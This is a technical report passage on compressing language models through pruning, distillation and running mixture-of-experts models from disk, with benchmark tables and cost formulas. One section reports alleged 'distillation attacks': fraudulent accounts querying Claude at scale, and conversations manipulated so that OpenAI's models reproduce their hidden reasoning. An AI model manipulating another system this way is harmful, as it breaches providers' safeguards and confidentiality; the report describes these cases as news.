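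Semi-structured pruning sets weights to zero in a regular pattern. In the most common version, at most two of every four neighbouring weights remain, and the file stores a 2-bit position for each remaining weight. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the A100 have tensor cores that support this two-in-four pattern. The cores use the positions to select the matching inputs and do half the multiplications, so in theory they run twice as fast.

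Structured pruning removes whole layers, attention heads (parallel units that retrieve information from earlier text) or channels (rows and columns of the weight tables). This leaves an ordinary, smaller model that needs no special chip or software, because it doesn't have to store the positions of the remaining weights or skip zeros.

### How SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights

Wanda, a method from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), takes account of the size of the inputs, as AWQ does, and scores each weight as follows:

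score = |weight| × ‖input‖

Here ‖input‖ is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a small sample of text. Wanda compares the weights that feed the same output and removes those with the lowest scores. Suppose an output has four weights and Wanda has to remove two:

| Weight | Size of input | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.10 | Keep |
| −0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | Remove |
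| 0.14 | 10 | 1.40 | Keep |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.48 | Remove |

Going by the size of the weights alone, it would have kept −0.32 and removed 0.14.

SparseGPT, from two of the researchers who developed GPTQ, also adjusts the weights that remain. It estimates the damage from removing a weight w as w² ÷ [H⁻¹]qq, where H again measures how strongly the inputs vary together. It removes the weights with the lowest estimated damage, then applies GPTQ's correction to the weights it has not yet processed, using zero in place of the rounded value.

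In 2023, the results looked very promising. *SparseGPT* (2023) reports removing 50 to 60% of the weights of Meta's OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Smaller models suffered more. Lu and colleagues list these perplexities for Wanda:

| Weights removed | Llama 7B | Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| 50%, anywhere | 7.79 | 6.28 |
| 50%, two in every four | 11.6 | 9.69 |
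| 60%, anywhere | 15.3 | 9.63 |
| 70%, anywhere | 214.9 | 105.0 |

Harder tests show more damage. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) applied two-in-four pruning to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, which hold most of its weights. The average score on four tests of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following fell from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT and to 19.0 with Wanda. Correcting the remaining weights evidently matters a lot for this model, but even with SparseGPT its programming score fell by 17 points.

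### Does the two-in-four pattern double the speed?

The two-in-four pattern halves the number of weights but adds one bit of position data per original weight. With one 16-bit scale for every 128 original weights in the 8-bit and 4-bit formats, a 32-billion-parameter model would need:

| Format | All weights | Two in every four | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 64 GB | 36 GB | 44% |
| 8 bits | 32.5 GB | 20.5 GB | 37% |
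| 4 bits | 16.5 GB | 12.5 GB | 24% |

A 4-bit model with two of every four weights pruned is exactly as large as an unpruned 3-bit model. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compares the two without retraining. On GSM8K, the pruned model scored 9.6 points lower than the 3-bit one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 18.4 points lower for Qwen3-8B. Extra bits reduce rounding errors, but they can't restore the missing weights. For random numbers that follow a bell curve, Qin calculates that this pruning causes a relative error of about 36% at every size tested, while rounding alone causes 27% at 3 bits and 12% at 4 bits.

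The measured speedup is also well short of twofold. With 8-bit numbers, Qin found that the pattern sped up the main multiplications by 1.65 times on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000. These figures are for processing long prompts. A complete model gains less, because pruning doesn't speed up its other parts. The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B and Sparse-Llama, a retrained two-in-four version, on an H100 with one user:

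| Version | Memory for weights | Tokens per second | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 15.0 GiB | 136 | 59.6% |
| 16 bits, two-in-four | 9.3 GiB | 115 | 62.4% |
| 8 bits | 8.5 GiB | 198 | 56.8% |
| 8 bits, two-in-four | 6.1 GiB | 234 | 61.2% |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. At 16 bits, pruning saved memory but slowed the model down. Switching to 8 bits saved more memory and made the model 46% faster. Pruning the 8-bit model then increased speed by another 18%, a useful gain but far less than a doubling.

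Even this gain depends on retraining. Without it, the pruned 8-bit model solved 3% of the GSM8K problems. Sparse-Llama's developers had retrained their model on 13 billion tokens. Qin retrained another copy on 1 billion tokens of different text. Its perplexity was almost the same as Sparse-Llama's (8.25 against 8.19), but at 8 bits it solved only 31% of the problems, half as many as Sparse-Llama. Good perplexity after pruning is therefore weak evidence that a model can still reason.

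Lee and colleagues avoided retraining by pruning less. They carefully chose half of each feed-forward table to leave intact and applied the two-in-four pattern to the rest. Qwen3-32B's average score fell by only 0.9 points, and it generated text up to 1.2 times as fast on Nvidia's B200 when producing 32 texts at once. By the formula above, the feed-forward weights take up 19% less memory at 8 bits.

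At 4 bits, another obstacle is the pattern in which weights must be removed. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the RTX 5090, has a fast 4-bit format whose sparse version keeps or removes weights in adjacent pairs. Qin measured multiplications 1.4 times as fast with the sparse version, but removing weights in pairs discards more of the important ones. After retraining on 1 billion tokens, the pruned model solved 13% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46% for the unpruned 4-bit model.

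### Minitron: removing whole parts and retraining

Nvidia's Minitron method removes whole parts of a model, then recovers lost performance by distillation from the original. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used it to shrink the 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 to about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They ran 1,024 text samples through the model to rank its heads and channels by the strength of their outputs. They then briefly retrained fewer than 20 candidate shapes for the smaller model and continued with the best.

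Retraining the 8-billion-parameter version took 94 billion tokens, a fortieth of the 3.8 trillion that Nvidia had used to train Nemotron-3 8B from scratch. The pruned model scored 63.8 on MMLU, against 54.7 for Nemotron-3 8B and 66.6 for the original Nemotron-4. This comparison overstates the benefit of pruning, because Nemotron-3 was an older model and the 94 billion tokens don't include the 8 trillion used to train the original Nemotron-4. For the whole family of three models, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that pruning reduced the training computation by a factor of 1.8.

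In a follow-up paper, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) made two 4.5-billion-parameter models from Llama 3.1 8B. One has all 32 of the original layers, made narrower, and the other has 16 layers at full width. The table compares their results with those for two-in-four pruning.

| Original model | Pruning | Score before and after | Measured speedup |
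|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Sreenivas and colleagues) | Narrower layers, retrained | MMLU 65.3 → 60.5; GSM8K 48.6 → 41.2 | 1.8× |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Sreenivas and colleagues) | Half the layers, retrained | MMLU 65.3 → 58.7; GSM8K 48.6 → 16.8 | 2.7× |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits (Qin) | Two-in-four, retrained | GSM8K 56.8 → 61.2 | 1.18×, one user |
| Qwen3-32B at 8 bits (Lee and colleagues) | Partly two-in-four, not retrained | Average of four tests 71.7 → 70.8 | Up to 1.2×, 32 texts at once |

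Structured pruning produced much larger speedups, but these two models lost accuracy even after retraining on 94 billion tokens. The version with half the layers was the fastest, probably because a chip has to process layers one after another, but it was also much worse at mathematics. Nvidia later fine-tuned it on mathematics, code and instructions, and it then scored 71% on GSM8K, compared with 84% for Meta's instruction-tuned original. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a different fine-tuning of the same model that recovered only 49% of the original's GSM8K score and 34% of its score on a programming test. The training after pruning seems to heavily affect how much ability returns.

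A milder cut did less harm. Sreenivas and colleagues reduced Mistral NeMo from 12.2 billion parameters to 8.4 billion and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. Its MMLU score rose from 69.0 to 69.5 and its GSM8K score from 56.4 to 58.5.

Nvidia pruned later models to meet a particular hardware limit. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes cutting a 12-billion-parameter model to 9 billion so that it could handle 128,000 tokens of text on a 22 GiB card at 16-bit precision. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes a model with Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size memory of the text instead of a growing cache. Cutting that memory from 128 channels to 96 made this part of the calculation 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, close to the 1.33 times expected from the smaller size.

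### Pruning or quantization for the same memory?

Quantization usually preserves more ability than removing weights does for the same memory. The narrower 4.5-billion-parameter Minitron model takes 9 GB at 16 bits and kept 85% of the original's GSM8K score. The full Llama 3.1 8B takes about 5.7 GB at 4 bits, even if its token tables stay at 16 bits. In Qin's test, it kept 90% of its GSM8K score, and the loss was within the margin of error.

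Developers can shrink mixture-of-experts models by removing whole experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) tests this on three models, comparing versions that lose a quarter of their experts and store the rest at 4 bits with versions of the same size that keep every expert at about 3 bits. Keeping every expert gave better results on general and knowledge tests. Most of the difference was on MMLU, where those versions scored 2 to 11 points higher.

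Pruning becomes more attractive when further quantization would noticeably harm the model. In *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), quantizing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 3 bits had essentially no effect on its performance on two programming tests, but quantizing it to 2 bits clearly made it worse. A version with fewer experts, selected for programming and stored at 4 to 5 bits, did better than the 2-bit version on one test and equally well on the other. It was no faster, since each token still used the same number of weights. Selecting experts for programming also probably makes the model worse at other things.

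Liang, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompress*, combined the two methods for game characters on an RTX 5070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory. The original 12.4-billion-parameter model needed 8.8 GiB, far less than its 16-bit weights alone would take, and 1.15 seconds per reply. The pruned version met limits of 4 GiB and 0.75 seconds, leaving most of the card's memory free for the game. Because parameter count is a poor guide to speed, their program measured how fast different layer shapes ran on the card. Of two models with the same number of parameters, the deeper, narrower one took 35% longer.

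The same program cut Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion while keeping 95% of its average score. At 16 bits, the pruned model takes up 148 GB. The original would take up 120 GB at 8 bits, so quantization alone would have saved more memory.

### Pruning or training a new small model?

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruned models with new models of the same design. They trained a model with Llama-3.1-8B's design on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its weights in various ways, and retrained the result on 50 billion more. They trained the new models on either 50 billion tokens, to match the retraining, or 250 billion, to match the whole process. The table gives average scores on eight fairly easy tests.

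| What they removed | Pruned and retrained | New, 50 billion tokens | New, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Channels | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Two in every four weights (SparseGPT) | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| Single weights anywhere (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

Pruning is a good shortcut if a large model already exists and the budget for further training is small. With enough training, new models overtook those made by removing layers or channels. Only models pruned by zeroing scattered individual weights kept a clear advantage, and they don't run faster on ordinary hardware. The initial advantage from pruning also shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more of the model, and had nearly vanished when they removed 81%.

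Real original models were trained on far more than 200 billion tokens, which should make pruning them more worthwhile. But the companies that make the best small models train them on tens of trillions of tokens, and at that scale the head start from pruning a trained model probably matters much less. This would help explain why most of the pruned models in the densing-law study had a lower density than their originals.

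### Why few popular models come as pruned versions

Anyone with a suitable GPU can quantize a new model within hours and share the result, but structured pruning requires a training run that few people can afford. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that making a 4.5-billion-parameter Minitron model took 194 billion training tokens and 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 GPUs. That total includes about 100 billion tokens to adapt the original model to Nvidia's training text.

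Two-in-four models have also lost much of their software support. The widely used inference program vLLM removed support for the pattern in 2026 because few people used it, according to Qin. Red Hat AI and vLLM Project's *LLM Compressor* (2024), a compression tool, also removed support, and its documentation cites "lack of hardware support and usage". Nvidia's chips still support the pattern, so low demand was probably the main reason.

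Structured pruning is more common than it appears from download pages, because developers release the pruned models as new ones. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned and distilled its Mistral Small 3.1 into a 14-billion-parameter model, then repeated the process to make models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. This took less computation than training each from scratch. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a Polish model made in a similar way. The results are ordinary small models, which users can quantize like any other.

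## How much can distillation pass to a small model, and does it need a stronger teacher?

Distillation can pass a large model's reasoning skills to a small one with much less computation than it took to develop them. The student can outperform its teacher if it also learns from something else. The teacher doesn't have to be the strongest model available, and a weaker one sometimes works better.

### Three ways to teach a small model

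The original form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary training compares these probabilities with the one token that follows in the text, while distillation compares them with the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss as

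loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability))

A temperature τ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. Busbridge and colleagues got the best students with τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup". The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student's score for a word up or down. This push equals the target minus the student's probability.

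| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push from the text | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| mug | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| shoe | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The distillation loss is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.02. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's. Training on the text alone would lower the student's probability for "mug", because the writer happened to choose "cup". Distillation raises that probability, so the student learns from a single sentence that "mug" is also a sensible answer.

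This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. In practice, that requires having the teacher's weights, since commercial services generally return only text. The teacher and student must also share a vocabulary.

The second form needs only the text the teacher writes, which the student trains on like any other text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, notes that most people now mean this by "distillation", though "synthetic data" would describe it better. If the teacher completed the tea sentence 100 times, it would write "cup" about 60 times and "mug" about 30, so the student could learn roughly the same probabilities but would need many more examples. With reasoning models, the most valuable text is the reasoning that comes before the answer. Makers of closed models usually hide this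 reasoning, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that answers without it would be very hard to train on.

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. In the third form, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates it. The teacher can evaluate each token using its own probabilities, for which the developer again needs the teacher's weights. It can also score the finished answer, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Scoring requires only the teacher's written output, so a developer can buy it through a paid service.

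### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known test of distillation against reinforcement learning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then trained six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on them, without any reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, it trained the original version of one of the six, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, by reinforcement learning alone, for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

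| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
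| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning on every test, by 26 points in competition mathematics (AIME) and 17 in programming. The distilled 32B model kept 91% of R1's AIME score with 1/21 of the parameters. At 4 bits per weight, its weights take up 16 GB, compared with 336 GB for R1.

The comparison is a little unfair to reinforcement learning because it leaves out the computation needed to train the large model, R1, in the first place. The two methods also work well together, and DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve the students substantially.

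How much of the teacher's performance a student keeps depends on the test. The 7B model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 57% on LiveCodeBench. The 1.5B model kept 36% of R1's score on AIME and scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA Diamond. The student's earlier training matters too. A distilled 70B Llama model scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly less than the Qwen model half its size.

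Small models can learn some reasoning without a teacher. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B by reinforcement learning alone. That model came out before the first reasoning models, so it could not have been trained on their outputs. After this training, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. The distilled 7B model scored far higher, at 55.5%, though it started from a newer Qwen model. DeepSeek's early attempts with another 7B model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME.

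Newer models such as Muse Glimmer combine distillation with reinforcement learning, so their effects are harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites Olmo 3, a fully open model that outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

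### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

Busbridge and colleagues studied the choice of teacher systematically. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and had the students match the teachers' probabilities. This formula predicted the students' loss to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

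L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text and L_T is the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens used for distillation, and the other letters are positive constants.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or is trained on more text, as in the Chinchilla formula. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term, L_T, but raises the second. Beyond some point, which depends on the student, the second effect is larger and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

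The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text is as good as a large one with the same loss, and it takes less compute to run. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues later found that a rule of this kind holds only when every teacher has the best balance of size and training text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the best teacher also depends on how much training the student gets.

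Distillation also has to be worth its cost. Ignoring some corrections for small models, the total computation is

operations = 6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T is the teacher's number of parameters and D_T is the number of tokens used to train it. The three terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. Take a student with 3 billion parameters, a teacher with 30 billion and a trillion tokens of distillation. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10²² operations, and running the teacher takes 6 × 10²². Even if the teacher already exists, the same computation would be enough to train the student in the ordinary way on 4.3 trillion tokens instead of one trillion.

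Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. Above the threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. A company that wants only one small model and has no teacher should train the small model directly. Google and Mistral, which already have large models and make families of smaller ones, are much better placed to benefit.

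Today's small models may be past this threshold during pre-training. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 70 times the most that Busbridge and colleagues used, so their formula can't confirm this. The formula also doesn't cover the later stages of training, where students learn to reason from far less text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain only about 4 billion tokens. Distillation helps most when the student has little text to learn from, so the strong results of R1's students are compatible with the formula.

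Experience with reasoning models also suggests that the strongest teacher isn't always best. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, have struggled to get better results by switching to the strongest models as teachers. The best teacher was often a smaller model that nobody expected to do well.

### How can a student overtake its teacher?

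In some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher. The formula above doesn't allow for this, because with positive constants it always gives the student a higher loss. Even perfect imitation would only make the student equal to its teacher. But some of the teachers in the experiments were smaller than their students, and a larger student may be able to learn the general pattern in its teacher's predictions without copying all the errors.

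Developers have more dependable ways to get past the teacher's level, such as training the student only on the teacher's best work. If a teacher solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, five attempts include at least one correct solution 92% of the time. A program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, so the student trains only on correct solutions even though most of the teacher's attempts fail. DeepSeek used this kind of selection in training R1 itself.

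Further training can also take a student past its teacher. Nvidia's pruned version of Mistral NeMo slightly outscored the original after retraining. Reinforcement learning isn't limited to the teacher's level, because the reward comes from checking the answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without worked examples of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 this way. But R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, and the weaker results with 7B models suggest that a small model gains less from reinforcement learning without a teacher to start it off.

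Running a model longer can also make up some of the difference. When the distilled 32B model answered each AIME problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 83.3%, more than R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. But the same voting method raised R1's score to 86.7%, which only the distilled 70B model matched.

These gains are easiest to get where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match a teacher a hundred times its size across a broad range of abilities. It gives GPT-5 mini as an example of a more modest reduction, and thinks it may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the mini model only about 56% of the time, but OpenAI's mini models often do worse on knowledge-heavy tests.

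### Accusations of copying through paid access

If small models improved only by copying large ones, their progress would depend on someone continuing to train better large models and letting others use them. In 2026, US companies argued that Chinese developers depend on US models in this way. Most of the accused companies make large models as well as small ones, but they are among the main sources of open-weight models that people can run at home.

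In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a marking scheme; the grades would serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

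Other companies have made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that one group sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that began in early July and aimed to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated conversations so that the models would reproduce the reasoning, and did not break OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

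The US government made the broadest claim. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 only for a later update. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on that model.

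### How much of the progress comes from copying?

There is fairly good evidence that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. Lambert doubts that copying matters as much as the American companies claim, but he accepts that it explains why some Chinese models call themselves Claude. It is harder to tell how much worse the Chinese companies' models would be without copying.

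Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. For R1's students, it found that distillation cut the pre-training computation needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. (Epoch AI describes these students as learning from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training on text alone.) Epoch AI was wary of relying on either test because the results differed so much. After also considering Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models, it tentatively concluded that distillation saves several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

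The amount of text makes this plausible for MiniMax. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, 13 million exchanges would yield 130 billion tokens, over 30 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would yield only 1.5 billion, which fits Lambert's view that DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or preparing an internal model.

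*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would lose little if US companies cut off their access to US models. In this account, text copied from a teacher model mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which trains it on its own attempts and brings most of the improvement. A developer without a teacher could sample many answers from its own model and train on the correct ones, though this takes extra computation. It could also pay human experts to write solutions, as US companies do. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' output, and so has inside knowledge but also an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in the opposite conclusion, since they sell access to the models being copied.

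R1-Zero is the best evidence for Beren's argument, because it learned to reason at nearly R1's level without worked examples. It doesn't prove full independence from other AI models, since the model it started from may have been trained on text they wrote. The results for small models are evidence against the argument, because the 32B model did much worse without a teacher and some smaller ones barely improved. Cutting off access to a teacher would therefore probably do more harm to developers of small models, unless they had another one.

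Developers can also use open-weight models as teachers. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the US company Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. This was legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models this way. Open weights also let a developer use the teacher's output probabilities and full reasoning, which closed services hide.

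### What would happen if large models stopped improving?

Small models could keep improving for a while, because the best open-weight models are still far ahead of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Qwen4-35B-A3B by 21 points on the Intelligence Index, though nobody knows how much of that gap a model of Qwen4's size could close through distillation. Developers could keep using Kimi as a teacher even if every closed model disappeared.

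Progress would probably slow first in subjects where the open models are weak. Lambert thinks a frontier teacher helps most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies are far ahead. Without such a teacher, developers would have to write the first examples themselves or pay experts for them, and then create their own problems for reinforcement learning.

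Closed companies could cause a milder version of this slowdown by keeping their best models private or limiting who can use them. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. Such measures would delay small models most if the companies that train large open-weight models also stopped releasing them. As long as those companies keep releasing them, small models can learn from the frontier indirectly, after the large open-weight models have caught up.

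## How far can extra running time make up for too little memory?

A computer can run a model much larger than its memory by keeping most of the weights on disk. The largest open-weight models then take days to do work that would take an hour or two with the weights in memory. A small model can also make up for its size by writing more reasoning before it answers. This works up to a point in mathematics and programming, but the reasoning also uses memory.

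### Mixture-of-experts models save time, not memory

Running from disk is practical only because mixture-of-experts models read so few of their weights per token. Unlike an ordinary (dense) model, a mixture-of-experts model divides most of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. A router, itself a small part of the layer, gives every expert a share, with the shares adding up to 1. It keeps the K experts with the largest shares and rescales those shares so that they add up to 1 again. The layer then computes

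output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + … + g_K × E_K(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) is the first chosen expert's result, and g₁ is that expert's rescaled share. Suppose K is 2 and four experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The model runs the first two, weights their results by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and doesn't need to read the other two.

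A mixture-of-experts model needs to have all its experts available, because the router chooses again in every layer for every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers of 256 experts and uses 8 in each layer. If the choices were random, a text of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts. Real choices are more repetitive, but not by much. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that consecutive tokens share only about a quarter of the experts they use in each layer. Larger models use an even smaller fraction of their experts per token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 7.55 billion of its 386.55 billion expert parameters per token, or 2%, according to *PagedMoE* (2026).

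Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how fast it can run. The table applies the memory and speed formulas to two models at 4 bits per weight on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip, which has a memory bandwidth of 307 GB a second.

| | 35 billion total, 3 billion active | 27 billion, dense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 17.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
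| Weights read per token | 1.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Maximum speed | 205 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s |
| Shortest time for 100,000 tokens | 8 minutes | 73 minutes |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, needs 30% more memory than the dense Qwen3.5-27B but can run nine times as fast. The measured advantage is usually smaller. Sleeping Robots' blog post *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* lists speeds of 33.5 and 5.4 tokens a second respectively, a factor of six, on a desktop computer with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 processor.

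One reason is that mixture-of-experts models tend to fall further short of their maximum speed than dense models do. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives speeds for Apple's M4 Max chip, which reads 546 GB a second. A dense 70-billion-parameter model reads about 40 GB per token, so its limit is about 14 tokens a second, and it reached 8 to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, at 4.25 bits each, which would allow about 200 tokens a second, but it reached only 40 to 60. The small delays before each step of the calculation matter more when there is less to read.

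On very small computers the advantage shrinks further. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, which uses 1.3 of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, with Llama-3.2-1B, a dense model with about as many active parameters. OLMoE was 10% slower on a laptop. On an 8 GB Nvidia Jetson board it was 31% slower, used 2.1 times as much energy per token and filled the memory. The paper concludes that the resources needed to run a model on such hardware scale with its total parameters, but OLMoE has more than five times as many parameters as the Llama model and would have been over 80% slower if that were true.

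For a given amount of memory, a dense model is often more capable than a mixture-of-experts model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* lists scores on version 4 of the Intelligence Index of 46 for the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up 15 GB, and 43 for the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which takes up 19 GB. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, scored 47 but takes up 81 GB even after heavy quantization. A mixture-of-experts model therefore helps a computer that is short of memory only if the experts can be kept in cheaper memory or storage.

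### Colibrì: a 744-billion-parameter model on a laptop

A solid-state drive costs far less per gigabyte than memory but is far slower. The drive in the Sleeping Robots test delivered about 3 GB a second, a hundredth of the M5 Pro's memory bandwidth. At that rate, a dense 27-billion-parameter model kept entirely on disk would take 4.5 seconds per token.

In July, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* that a free program, Colibrì, could run GLM-5.2 on a computer with 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 terabytes in the title is the model's size at 16 bits per weight (744 billion × 2 bytes), but Colibrì uses a 4-bit version about a quarter of that size.

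According to the developer's *Show HN* post introducing Colibrì, the program keeps in memory the 9.9 GB of the model that every token uses, and leaves the experts, about 370 GB, on disk. Each token needs about 11 GB of experts, and Colibrì keeps recently used ones in whatever memory is left so that it doesn't have to read them from disk again.

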